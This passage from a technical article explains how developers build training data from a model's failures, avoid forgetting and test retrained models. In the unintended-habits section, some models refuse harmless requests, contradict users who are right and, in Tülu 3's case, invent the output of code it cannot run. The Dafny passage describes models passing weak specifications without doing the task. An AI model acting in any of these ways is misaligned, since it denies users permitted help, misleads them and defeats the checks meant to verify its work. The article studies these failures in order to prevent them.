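The student was Llama 2 7B and the teacher was GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, so the size of the gains is mainly of historical interest. Starting from 100 school mathematics problems, ten rounds raised the student's accuracy from 1.6% to 23.7%. Rewriting problems whether or not the student had solved them gave 18.1%, and adding 471 more real problems gave 19.9%. On another task, sorting questions by type, real data gave an accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 78.8% for the teacher's examples.

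The teacher works only from the real seed examples, not from its own earlier output, because some of its problems contained logical errors that variants of those problems could repeat.

This rule also keeps the dataset small. Suppose the student gets half of its examples wrong in every round. If the teacher wrote a variant of every example the student got wrong, including those the teacher had written itself, 100 seed examples would grow to $100\times1.5^{10}$, or about 5,800, after ten rounds. If it writes variants only of the seeds, the total is $100+10\times50=600$. In the experiment, the teacher wrote 4,302 problems without the rule and 471 with it. The student's accuracy was about 24% with the smaller set and 18% with the larger one.

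Writing a few problems at a time also helped, probably because the teacher could focus later rounds on whatever the student still got wrong. When the teacher wrote a similar number in a single batch, accuracy reached only 16.3%.

Variants can also do harm. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, therefore ran a trial on each group of similar examples before generating more of them. They retrained the model on its usual data plus part of the group, and then measured

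$$\begin{aligned}GC&=\mathrm{Acc}(M',c)-\mathrm{Acc}(M,c)\\ IC&=\mathrm{Acc}(M,D)-\mathrm{Acc}(M',D)\end{aligned}$$

where $M$ is the old model, $M'$ is the retrained one, $c$ is an unused part of the group, and $D$ is a broad validation set. $GC$, or generalisation in context, is the benefit to new cases of the same kind. $IC$, or interference in context, is the harm to overall accuracy. If a trial raised the heating classifier's accuracy on unused negation messages from 75% to 87% but lowered its overall accuracy from 92% to 91%, $GC$ would be 12 points and $IC$ would be 1.

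A high $GC$ can be misleading by itself. When He and colleagues built groups of film reviews in which every review had the same label, the average $GC$ was 13 points, but the average $IC$ was 19. Training on such a group probably just taught the model to give that label more often. Groups based on the model's own internal representation had a $GC$ of only 1.1 points but did almost no harm.

In the trials, the researchers also found a task for which new data would not help. The model had to decide whether two questions were duplicates, and every way of grouping the questions caused high interference. The labels were inconsistent. For example, "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" were labeled duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" were not. The researchers concluded that the dataset needed cleaning.

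For the other tasks, GPT-3 wrote new sentences, and 12 people had 90 minutes each to label them. The researchers kept the sentences that the person and the current model labelled differently. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy on the ten weakest groups rose from 60.6% to 64.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 93.5% to 93.6%. Training instead on automatic paraphrases of the same groups lowered overall accuracy to 86.5%. The groups averaged only 88 test items, so the gains in individual groups are uncertain.

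Companies use similar methods on current models. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that analyses a model's errors on training pages. The system then generates variants of those pages that keep whatever made them difficult. The team leaves out validation documents and anything derived from them, and checks separately for regressions. *Logics-STEM* (2026) used 34,000 synthetic examples based on a model's failures to improve its reasoning in mathematics and science.

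### Building new problems from concepts

A variant usually keeps much of the failed problem's structure. SwS, a system by Liang, Li and colleagues, keeps only the concepts behind the failures and combines them into new problems. KITE, the system in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, similarly generates questions from a profile of weak skills.

SwS begins with 200 steps of reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems, and records the model's pass rate on each problem in every pass through the data. If $a_t$ is the pass rate in pass $t$, the problem counts as a weakness when

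$$\max_t a_t<0.5\quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{slope}(a_1,\dots,a_T)<0$$

In other words, the pass rate stays below 50% and is falling. A problem with pass rates of 38%, 25% and 13% meets both conditions. One with 13%, 25% and 38% doesn't, because the model is still learning to solve it. Taken literally, the formula also leaves out problems that the model never solves, because a pass rate that stays at zero isn't falling. The paper's text includes those problems, so the formula may not be exactly what the researchers used.

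The rule selected 915 of about 12,000 problems for the 7B model and 1,905 of 17,545 for a 32B model. SwS then makes new problems as follows:

1. **Extract the concepts.** A larger language model lists what each failed problem requires. For one geometry problem, the list included the properties of equilateral triangles and the formula for distances in three dimensions.
2. **Divide the budget.** Each category, such as algebra or geometry, gets a share of the new problems in proportion to its failure rate.
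3. **Recombine the concepts.** SwS draws several concepts from one category, favouring those that often occur together or have similar embeddings. This avoids combinations that make no sense.
4. **Write and rate the problems.** The larger model plans how the concepts could fit together and then writes a problem. Language models rate each one several times as bad, acceptable or perfect. For the 32B model, this removed 78% of the problems that reached the check.
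5. **Find the answer.** A model trained for reasoning solves each problem several times. SwS keeps the problem only if at least 50% of the answers agree.
6. **Check the difficulty.** The model in training attempts the problem, and SwS keeps it if the pass rate is between 25% and 75%, so that it gives a training signal. With eight attempts, that means two to six right answers.

The budget formula is

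$$n_i=N\,\frac{F_i}{\sum_j F_j}$$

where $N$ is the total number of new problems, $n_i$ is the number for category $i$, and $F_i$ is that category's failure rate. With failure rates of 30% in geometry, 15% in algebra and 5% in probability, the categories would get 60%, 30% and 10% of the new problems. The original number of problems in a category makes no difference, so a small category can get a large share.

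From an initial budget of a million problems, the researchers selected 40,000 for each model and added them to the original training set. They then trained for another 600 steps. The baseline was the same model after the same first stage, trained further on the original problems for the same number of steps. The table gives average scores on eight mathematics tests:

| Qwen2.5 model | Baseline | With SwS | Gain in points | Gain using 32-run AIME scores |
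|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The last column replaces the single AIME runs in the published averages with averages over 32 runs. Two of the eight tests are editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and each has only 30 questions, so a single run can be misleading. On AIME 2025, the 32B baseline scored 6.7% in the single run but averaged 24.6% over 32 runs. Using the 32-run averages cuts the 32B model's gain almost in half.

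The baseline controls for the amount of training but not for new problems. The gain therefore includes the effect of 40,000 new problems, answered by other models, as well as any effect of targeting.

The improvement in the weak areas was uneven. Compared with the baseline, the 7B model solved 20% more of the intermediate algebra problems it had kept failing, but only 5% more of the geometry ones. Easy new problems raised test scores quickly and then stopped helping, while harder ones raised them more slowly but for longer.

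### Showing where a correction stops

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* introduces Forge, a system that, unlike SwS, deliberately produces boundary examples. In Forge, a language model reads each failed attempt and adds it to an existing failure mode, starts a new mode or improves the description of an old one.

In one run, an AI agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it looked only at the first page of results. It later accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. Forge filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search", a description that could apply to any app with several pages of results.

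Forge generates each new example from a failure mode's description and one of its failed attempts, and specifies one of four directions in which to vary it. The paper illustrates them with a question about the actor who played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future*. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark expected the full name, "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge generated these questions, shortened here:

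| Direction | New question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: the correction still applies | What is the full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black*? | Willard Carroll Smith II |
| Negative: the correction would be wrong in a similar case | What is the professional name of the Oscars host born Caryn Elaine Johnson? | Whoopi Goldberg |
| Boundary: one changed condition reverses the answer | By what name is Michael Andrew Fox known professionally? | Michael J. Fox |
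| Stress: the correction applies despite distractions | What is the full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday"? (The context includes articles about other people called Prince.) | Prince Rogers Nelson |

If all the new questions were positive, a model could learn to give the full name every time, and it would answer all of them correctly but get the Whoopi Goldberg question wrong. The negative and boundary questions prevent this because the right answer to both is the professional name, which the model was already in the habit of giving. For the heating company, a stress example might be "The boiler was broken, leaking and making a terrible noise last week, but it is not broken any more".

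A second agent then checks that each example is valid, with a correct answer and nothing missing, and that it tests the intended failure mode in the intended direction. Both agents can use tools suited to the task, such as Wikipedia search. Of 270 attempts on four benchmarks, 234 passed, 11 produced malformed output, and 25 failed one or both checks.

Forge mainly improves prompts, the written instructions a model receives, and does not change the model's weights. Across eight benchmarks, the average score was 64.2% with prompt improvement alone. Adding examples based on random training items lowered it to 62.4%. Basing the examples on failure modes instead raised it to 68.2%, and adding the four directions raised it to 72.2%.

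The researchers also used Forge's examples to train the weights of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by reinforcement learning. The model was more accurate than after the same number of training steps on the original data alone: 65% versus 57% on questions that require several searches, 73% versus 69% on labelling financial terms, and 51% versus 43% on predicting criminal charges. Each test had 100 items and the researchers ran each version once, so chance could explain much of any single difference. They did not compare Forge's data with an equal amount of untargeted data.

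### Who supplies the right answers

A new example needs a right answer, or at least a way to recognise one. Dreossi and colleagues got their labels from the image generator, while He and colleagues relied on human work for theirs. Where a task has explicit rules, a program can check the answers. *VISA* (2026), which generates instructions for models that process images and text, attaches a check to each requirement in an instruction. The same checks later supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Reusing them saves work, but a faulty check could let a bad example into the training data and then reward wrong answers to it.

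A check can also work correctly and still test the wrong thing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) deals with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that a program meets its written specification. Some specifications were so weak that a model could satisfy them without doing the intended task. For example, if a sorting program's specification required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

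Without a program to check the answers, developers often ask a model several times and take the most common answer. Liang, Li and colleagues measured how well this works with a teacher that was generally weaker than its student. They used 500 mathematics problems with known answers:

| Teacher's answers kept | Problems left | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to each problem | 500 | 80.6% |
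| The most common answer | 500 | 85.4% |
| The most common answer, if more than half agree | 444 | 94.4% |
| As above, if the student also gives it in at least 25% of attempts | 407 | 97.5% |

The filters reduced the number of wrong answers from about 97 to about 10, but discarded 93 problems. The discarded problems were probably harder than average, so some might have been especially useful for training.

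The student's attempts can also expose problems that have no solution. In one generated problem, D was the midpoint of BC, but BD was 3 longer than DC, which is impossible. The problem still came with a reference answer of 15/2. The student never gave that answer, so the student's pass rate on the problem was zero and the difficulty filter would remove it.

### When the generator shares the model's error

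Agreement between two models is good evidence that a label is right only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 messages containing negations for the heating company and gives 100 of them the wrong label. A second model checks the labels and is also wrong 10% of the time, but independently of the first. It approves 10 of the wrong labels and 810 of the right ones, so about 1.2% of the approved messages are mislabelled. If the second model misreads the same 100 messages as the first, it approves all 1,000, and 10% of the approved messages are mislabelled. Those errors would all concern negation, which is what the company is trying to fix.

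The SwS study includes an example of a student mistake that could spread in this way. When asked for $99^2+99+1$, the student rewrote it as $(99+1)^2$ and answered 10,000. The teacher gave the right answer, 9,901. If the teacher had usually made the same mistake, its most common answer would have been 10,000. If the student had also given that answer in half of its attempts, the problem would have passed both the agreement and difficulty filters, and training would have rewarded the mistake.

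Forge runs a similar risk because GPT-5.5 both generates and verifies its examples. Searching Wikipedia can correct a wrong fact, but it is less likely to help if the model misunderstands the task in the same way during generation and verification. The 87% verification pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the examples are correct.

A model may also rate its own problems too highly. The SwS researchers had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct do every step, from writing the problems to rating and answering them. It rated far more of its problems as perfect than the judges in the standard version did, and the model in training solved nearly half of the problems on every attempt. The trained model's average on the eight tests rose by 1.2 points, but its 32-run scores fell by 1.8 points on AIME 2024 and 4.5 points on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that the original training set was already well suited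 to AIME, which may explain part of the drop.

The heating company can avoid some shared errors by getting its labels from another source. Its repair records show when engineers fixed each fault, which can help people label real messages that customers sent afterwards. For generated messages, someone who hasn't seen the labels can check a random sample. If they find no label errors in 100 messages, the true error rate is probably below 3%. Boundary examples need their own sample, because 100 messages drawn from the whole set might include only a few of them.

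## Training on the new data without losing old abilities

The heating company now has its new messages about negation, along with boundary examples, and someone has checked the labels. Its classifier chooses between two labels, so the developers can train it on each message with the correct label. Developers of a chatbot, which writes its answers, also have to decide what to do with the failed answer. In both cases, training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so a repair can damage unrelated abilities, a problem researchers call forgetting.

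### What happens to the failed answer

Supervised fine-tuning ignores it. The developers supply a correct answer $y^*$ to the prompt $x$, and training lowers

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x,\,y^*_{<t}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next word $y^*_t$, after the prompt and the earlier words of the correct answer. The model therefore only learns to continue text that somebody else wrote. As with the driver who never leaves the middle of the road, the training data contain no recoveries from the model's own mistakes.

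Preference training uses the failed answer as a bad example, next to a corrected one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used a version of a method called SimPO, with the loss

$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-1\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives the corrected answer 10% of the time and the failed one 40%, which gives a loss of 2.47. If training cuts the failed answer to 1% and leaves the corrected one at 10%, the loss falls to 0.24. But the model now gives some other answer 89% of the time, and the loss doesn't depend on whether that answer is good.

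Reinforcement learning makes a failed answer less likely. GRPO uses the same rule to lower the probability of every word in that answer, including the words that were fine.

Self-distillation trains a model to do without help what it can already do with help. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model in two roles. The student answers a question without help. The teacher, a slowly updated copy, also sees a correct demonstration, and calculates how likely each possible next word is at every point in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This can work because the model does much better with a demonstration. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the tasks alone and 100% with a demonstration for each.

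*iSDFT* (2026) lists other kinds of help for the teacher, such as the full solution or an instruction to be brief. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher sees the error message when the student's program fails, along with a correct program if another of the student's attempts succeeded. The error message can help even when every attempt fails, in which case GRPO has nothing to learn from.

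With this method, the results were worse when the teacher saw the failed program as well as the consequences of the failure. The teacher's new attempt produced the same output as the failed one 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the teacher didn't see the program. The trained student solved 44.5% of the problems instead of 48.3%.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Training data are on-policy if the current model produced the outputs, and off-policy if they came from a person, another model or an older version. Reinforcement learning and self-distillation normally use on-policy data, while supervised fine-tuning and preference training often use off-policy data.

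Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one task and measured the average change on others, including mathematics and safety tests. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a larger model. The table gives the results in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement:

| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
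|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

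To find the cause, they then removed GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which made little difference in most cases. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

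*RL's Razor* tested whether learning from wrong answers explains the difference. On science questions, models trained with GRPO or with a variant that ignores wrong answers forgot little. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or SimPO forgot more, even though SimPO uses wrong answers. Pairing failed and corrected answers may therefore not protect against forgetting. But the wrong answers in this experiment came from another model, so it doesn't show what happens when developers use a model's own failures.

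The paper's explanation is that on-policy training changes the model less. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B. The old model gives A 40% of the time, B 10%, and a wrong answer 50%. Reinforcement learning that only removes the wrong answers produces a model that gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while imitating someone who always answers B produces one that gives B every time. Both new models are always right, but with the new model as $p$ and the old one as $q$, the divergence is 2.30 for the second and 0.69 for the first, which is the lowest possible for a model that is always right.

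When $p$ was the old model, a curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. In the image task, the researchers also worked out which correct labels were closest to the old model's outputs, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that the answers used in training affect forgetting more than the algorithm does, at least in a small model.

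The divergence only partly explains forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that the two were not always linked in their experiments, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that the divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests another possible cause. In its simplified mathematical model, imitation can damage old abilities even if every demonstration is correct, because the AI also fits the demonstrator's style.

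### A challenge to the on-policy account

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the reported forgetting came from poorly chosen training settings. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples per update. On the tool-calling task, supervised fine-tuning with lower values of both scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on old abilities. They also repeated the general-knowledge experiment in which Llama had lost 38.5 points on old abilities. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially nothing on the old ones.

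Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, and found that the model forgot less but never learned the new task as well as it did at a higher rate. Batch size may explain the disagreement, because small batches give more updates in each pass through the data, so a model can still learn the task in small steps.

The comparison in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* has the weakness that Joshi and colleagues describe. It chose each competing method's settings by performance on the new task alone, which favours settings that cause forgetting. Joshi and colleagues instead choose the settings with the highest sum of

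$$U=\Delta_{\text{new}}+\Delta_{\text{old}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is the change in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ is the average change on old ones. In the tool-calling example, the gentler settings win by 8.24 points. With settings chosen this way, supervised fine-tuning was competitive with self-distillation. Self-distillation still worked over a wider range of settings, but it also caused forgetting at some of them.

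On-policy data therefore seem to make forgetting easier to avoid, but are not essential. Other results fit this view. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained further by reinforcement learning lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the average score on old tasks fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with self-distillation, 41.8% with GRPO and 41.4% with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers. These differences are far smaller than those in the table above.

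Self-distillation also has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning when the corrected data contain only short answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers without any reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%. However, self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation. A 3B model also did worse with it than with supervised fine-tuning, probably because small models learn less from a demonstration. Some student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, although their prompts contained no such text.

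### Old data, penalties and restarts

Developers can also protect old abilities by adding terms to the training objective:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{old}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The second term is the loss on earlier training data, which developers mix with the new data in a method called replay. The third term penalises differences between the new model $\pi_\theta$ and the old one $\pi_0$. The coefficients $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of these two terms.

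*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tested replay by training very small models on English and then on Spanish. Without replay, a low learning rate reduced forgetting, but each further reduction in the rate helped less. With replay, the models could learn Spanish at a high learning rate and still keep their English, which made training much faster. Developers who don't have the original data can have the old model write substitute text before they train it on the new data.

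The effect of mixing also depends on the stage of training. Xiaomi-OCR-0, a small model that reads documents, had to learn to transcribe pages and answer questions about them. Adding the questions early in training lowered its transcription score from 93.59 to 93.26, while adding the same questions later raised it from 94.94 to 95.58. The changes are small, but they suggest that developers should test a mixture on the model they intend to repair.

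A drift penalty seems more useful for imitation than for reinforcement learning. It prevented most of the damage when Kaplan and colleagues taught a model new facts, but made little difference to GRPO in most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Applying the penalty to the failed prompts pulls the model back towards the wrong answers that the developers want to remove, so it is safer to use prompts $x$ that the old model handled well.

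Restoring old abilities afterwards is less reliable. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested a method that fine-tunes a model, then trains it on general prompts with the original model as teacher. The method recovered only part of what the model had lost.

Restarting from the original model in each round avoids accumulated damage but requires more training than continuing from the latest model. For example, developers might make 500 new examples in each of ten rounds. If they continue from the latest model and use only the new examples, they train on 5,000 examples in total. Restarting with everything collected so far means training on 500, then 1,000, and so on, for a total of 27,500.

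Continued training can preserve old abilities if the learning rate is low and the batches are small. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on science questions and then on tool calling. With aggressive settings in the second stage, the model reached 64.26% on tool calling but forgot much of the science. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it learned tool calling and retained about as much of the science as it did with self-distillation.

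### What the new data teach by accident

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model can also learn accidental patterns from each set, a result that Murray and colleagues call "chunky post-training". Targeted data is one more such set, so it carries the same risk. For example, if every negation message that the heating company generates mentions an engineer's visit, the classifier may learn that messages about engineers need no action.

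A cause of this kind may explain why Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct result. Murray and colleagues asked the same question about a grid of small sums. Haiku rejected most of them, but tended to accept sums where the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a patchier version of the problem. Both models can clearly add, so something in the form of the question must trigger a habit of contradicting the user.

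The researchers used their search tool, SURF, to look for five behaviours in the wrong context: writing code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics, contradicting a user who is right, and refusing a harmless request. The table gives the percentage of the 75 final outputs of each search that showed the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
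|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These are worst cases, not rates in ordinary use, but every model had several of the problems, and none was best on all five.

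To find the causes, the researchers turned to Tülu 3, whose training data are public. They built a tracing tool called TURF. A language model first lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response, and the tool groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. To trace a failure, TURF then takes these steps:

1. One model describes the bad response in ten attributes, without knowing what was wrong with it.
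2. A second model, which does know, picks the attributes most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
4. It counts which clusters of prompt attributes occur most often in the matching examples.
5. It names as the trigger whichever attribute of the failed prompt belongs to the cluster with the highest count.

For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt used formal language. TURF traced this to elaborate vocabulary, which had a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single set of coding exercises.

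A feature that is common throughout the training data gets a high raw count whether or not it caused the failure. If 80% of all training prompts were polite, politeness would score about 800 for almost any failure. TURF therefore identifies possible causes, and developers have to change the data and retrain to confirm one.

Murray and colleagues did this for Tülu 3's tendency to reject true facts. Its training data include about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. In about 250 of them, the user asks a question with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the right response is that he didn't. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained new models with different numbers of these false-premise questions and of similar questions with true premises. Removing false-premise questions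 made the models reject fewer true facts. Adding questions with true premises, which served as boundary examples, had the same effect.

They confirmed a second cause in the same way. Tülu 3 ends many solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 training examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it.

Some patterns that a model learns by accident lower its test scores. In one set of mathematics problems, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of the responses use a Python program for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the program's output. When the researchers added LaTeX formatting to other problems without changing their content, its responses used the program 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

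Even a small set of training examples can have unwanted side effects. Tülu 3 learned from just 220 prompts who had made it, but then sometimes claimed that its makers had also created other companies' models. After training on a few examples of refusing to give technical details of the iPhone 13, it refused to answer many kinds of harmless questions about the phone.

Later preference training and reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened such habits and sometimes weakened them, but generally did not remove them. The habits also appeared in all three sizes of Tülu 3, up to 405 billion weights. Developers therefore can't count on a later training stage or a larger model to remove habits introduced by a careless repair.

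The choice of objective doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data. In one set, for example, the correct answers contained a date unrelated to the question. They trained three Llama models on nine such datasets with supervised fine-tuning and two preference methods, DPO and KTO, producing 162 trained models.

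The preference methods did better in mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about documents, with an accuracy of about 40 to 48% compared with 30 to 34%. More misleading data often lowered accuracy but sometimes made no difference or raised it. Every training set in the study contained misleading patterns, so some of the gaps between methods may just show which method suits which task.

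### An acceptance test

Developers should decide before training what would make them reject the new model. The first part of the test covers old abilities, for which Joshi and colleagues use nine categories, including code, mathematics, general knowledge, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and refusal of harmful requests. Each category needs its own limit on how far the score may fall, because if refusal of harmful requests falls by 18 points and nothing else changes, the average over the nine categories falls by only 2.

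The second part covers harmless requests close to the repaired area. If the heating company trains its chatbot not to explain how to bypass a gas safety valve, it should check that the chatbot still explains how to turn off the gas. The experiments on false inventions show why this needs a separate test. All the retrained models rejected over 90% of the false claims, so a test using only false claims would not have revealed which models also rejected true facts.

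The third part compares the old and new models item by item. Suppose the heating company's retrained classifier gives these results on 1,000 messages that neither model trained on:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 875 | 45 |
| **Old model wrong** | 50 | 30 |

Out of 1,000 messages, the old model got 920 right and the new one got 925, so accuracy rose by 0.5 points, from 92.0% to 92.5%. This small net gain comes from fixing 50 of the old model's errors and making 45 new ones, which account for 60% of the new model's 75 errors. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) calls the extent of such changes churn, which here is 95 messages, or 9.5%.

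The gain could easily be luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 95 messages that changed. If repairs and regressions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 45 would occur about two times in three. The developers should also read the 45 regressions, because one missed gas leak could justify rejecting the model.

Regressions and repairs are harder to count because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of passing each of 300 questions, both before and after training, and always gets the same result on each of the other 700. With one try per question, developers would see, on average, 48 regressions and 48 repairs, even though the chatbot's pass rate on every question stayed the same.

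Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a change as reliable only if it was statistically significant and the pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points. The newer model was reliably better on 17% of the problems and worse on 6%. On an instruction-following test, the average rose by 1.9 points, with 11.3% of items better and 8.3% worse. When the researchers shuffled the answers between the two models, they found almost no reliable changes, so chance doesn't explain these figures.

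Trying each question fifty times takes a lot of compute, but a single try is unreliable. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of smaller models in which single tries missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that could predict regressions with little compute, such as low confidence, but found none that worked universally. A reasonable compromise is to run every item a few times, then do more runs of those that matter most or seem to have changed.

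Some regressions are mostly changes in format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 when the scoring program ignored small differences in format. A person may not notice an extra line in an answer, but it may break a program that reads the answer.

The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* describes a working version of such a test. The team looks for document regions that a group of other models reads consistently but its own model reads differently from one attempt to the next. Before analysing any errors, it splits these hard cases into a training set and a frozen validation set, keeping all regions from the same document together.

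An AI agent generates new examples from the training part and mixes them with ordinary data in a fixed ratio. After fine-tuning, the team tests the model on the frozen hard cases and separately checks for regressions elsewhere. Depending on the results, the agent accepts the recipe for making examples, adjusts it, or goes back to the diagnosis. The published experiments concern other parts of the training, so they don't show how much these targeted examples helped.

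Even a frozen validation set becomes somewhat less reliable with repeated use. If the agent tries 20 recipes and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is probably a little too high, because the recipe may have won partly by luck. The Xiaomi team therefore uses the set to choose recipes, not as an independent final test.

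## Comparing targeted data with the same amount of untargeted data

An acceptance test can show that a retrained model is better than the old one, but not that the choice of training data caused the improvement. Suppose the heating company adds 500 messages about negation and its accuracy on new messages rises from 92% to 94%. If 500 messages picked at random from the archive would have raised it to 93.5%, most of the gain came from more data, and the company could have skipped most of the diagnosis.

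### What has to be equal

Published gains usually have several causes. The gains Liang and colleagues reported for SwS, for example, also come from 40,000 extra problems, other models' answers and several rounds of filtering.

Targeting can also improve the quality of the data. *JudgeMix* (2026) trains software agents on recorded attempts in which an expert takes over at some steps. When the expert stepped in where a judge saw an error, rather than at random steps, the share of successful attempts was 27 percentage points higher, and agents trained on those attempts also did better. This is useful to a developer, but some of the agents' improvement may come from having more successful attempts to learn from.

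A matched-budget comparison isolates the choice of data. All its arms start from the same model and use the same generator, teacher, filters, training settings and compute. Each arm gets the same amount of new data, and only the rule for choosing the data differs. With a third arm that gets none of the new examples, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$\text{targeted}-\text{none}=(\text{untargeted}-\text{none})+(\text{targeted}-\text{untargeted})$$

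In the heating company's case the parts are 1.5 points for extra data and 0.5 for targeting.

"The same amount" can mean the same number of examples or tokens, or the same computing time or money, and the result may depend on which is matched. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) matched money. At budgets where model-written data had nearly reached its full effect, the same sum bought only 76 to 769 human examples, too few to improve the models much. Matching the number of examples would have hidden this. In a comparison of targeted and untargeted data, it would also leave out the work of searching for failures, which only targeted data requires.

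### Alibaba's three arms

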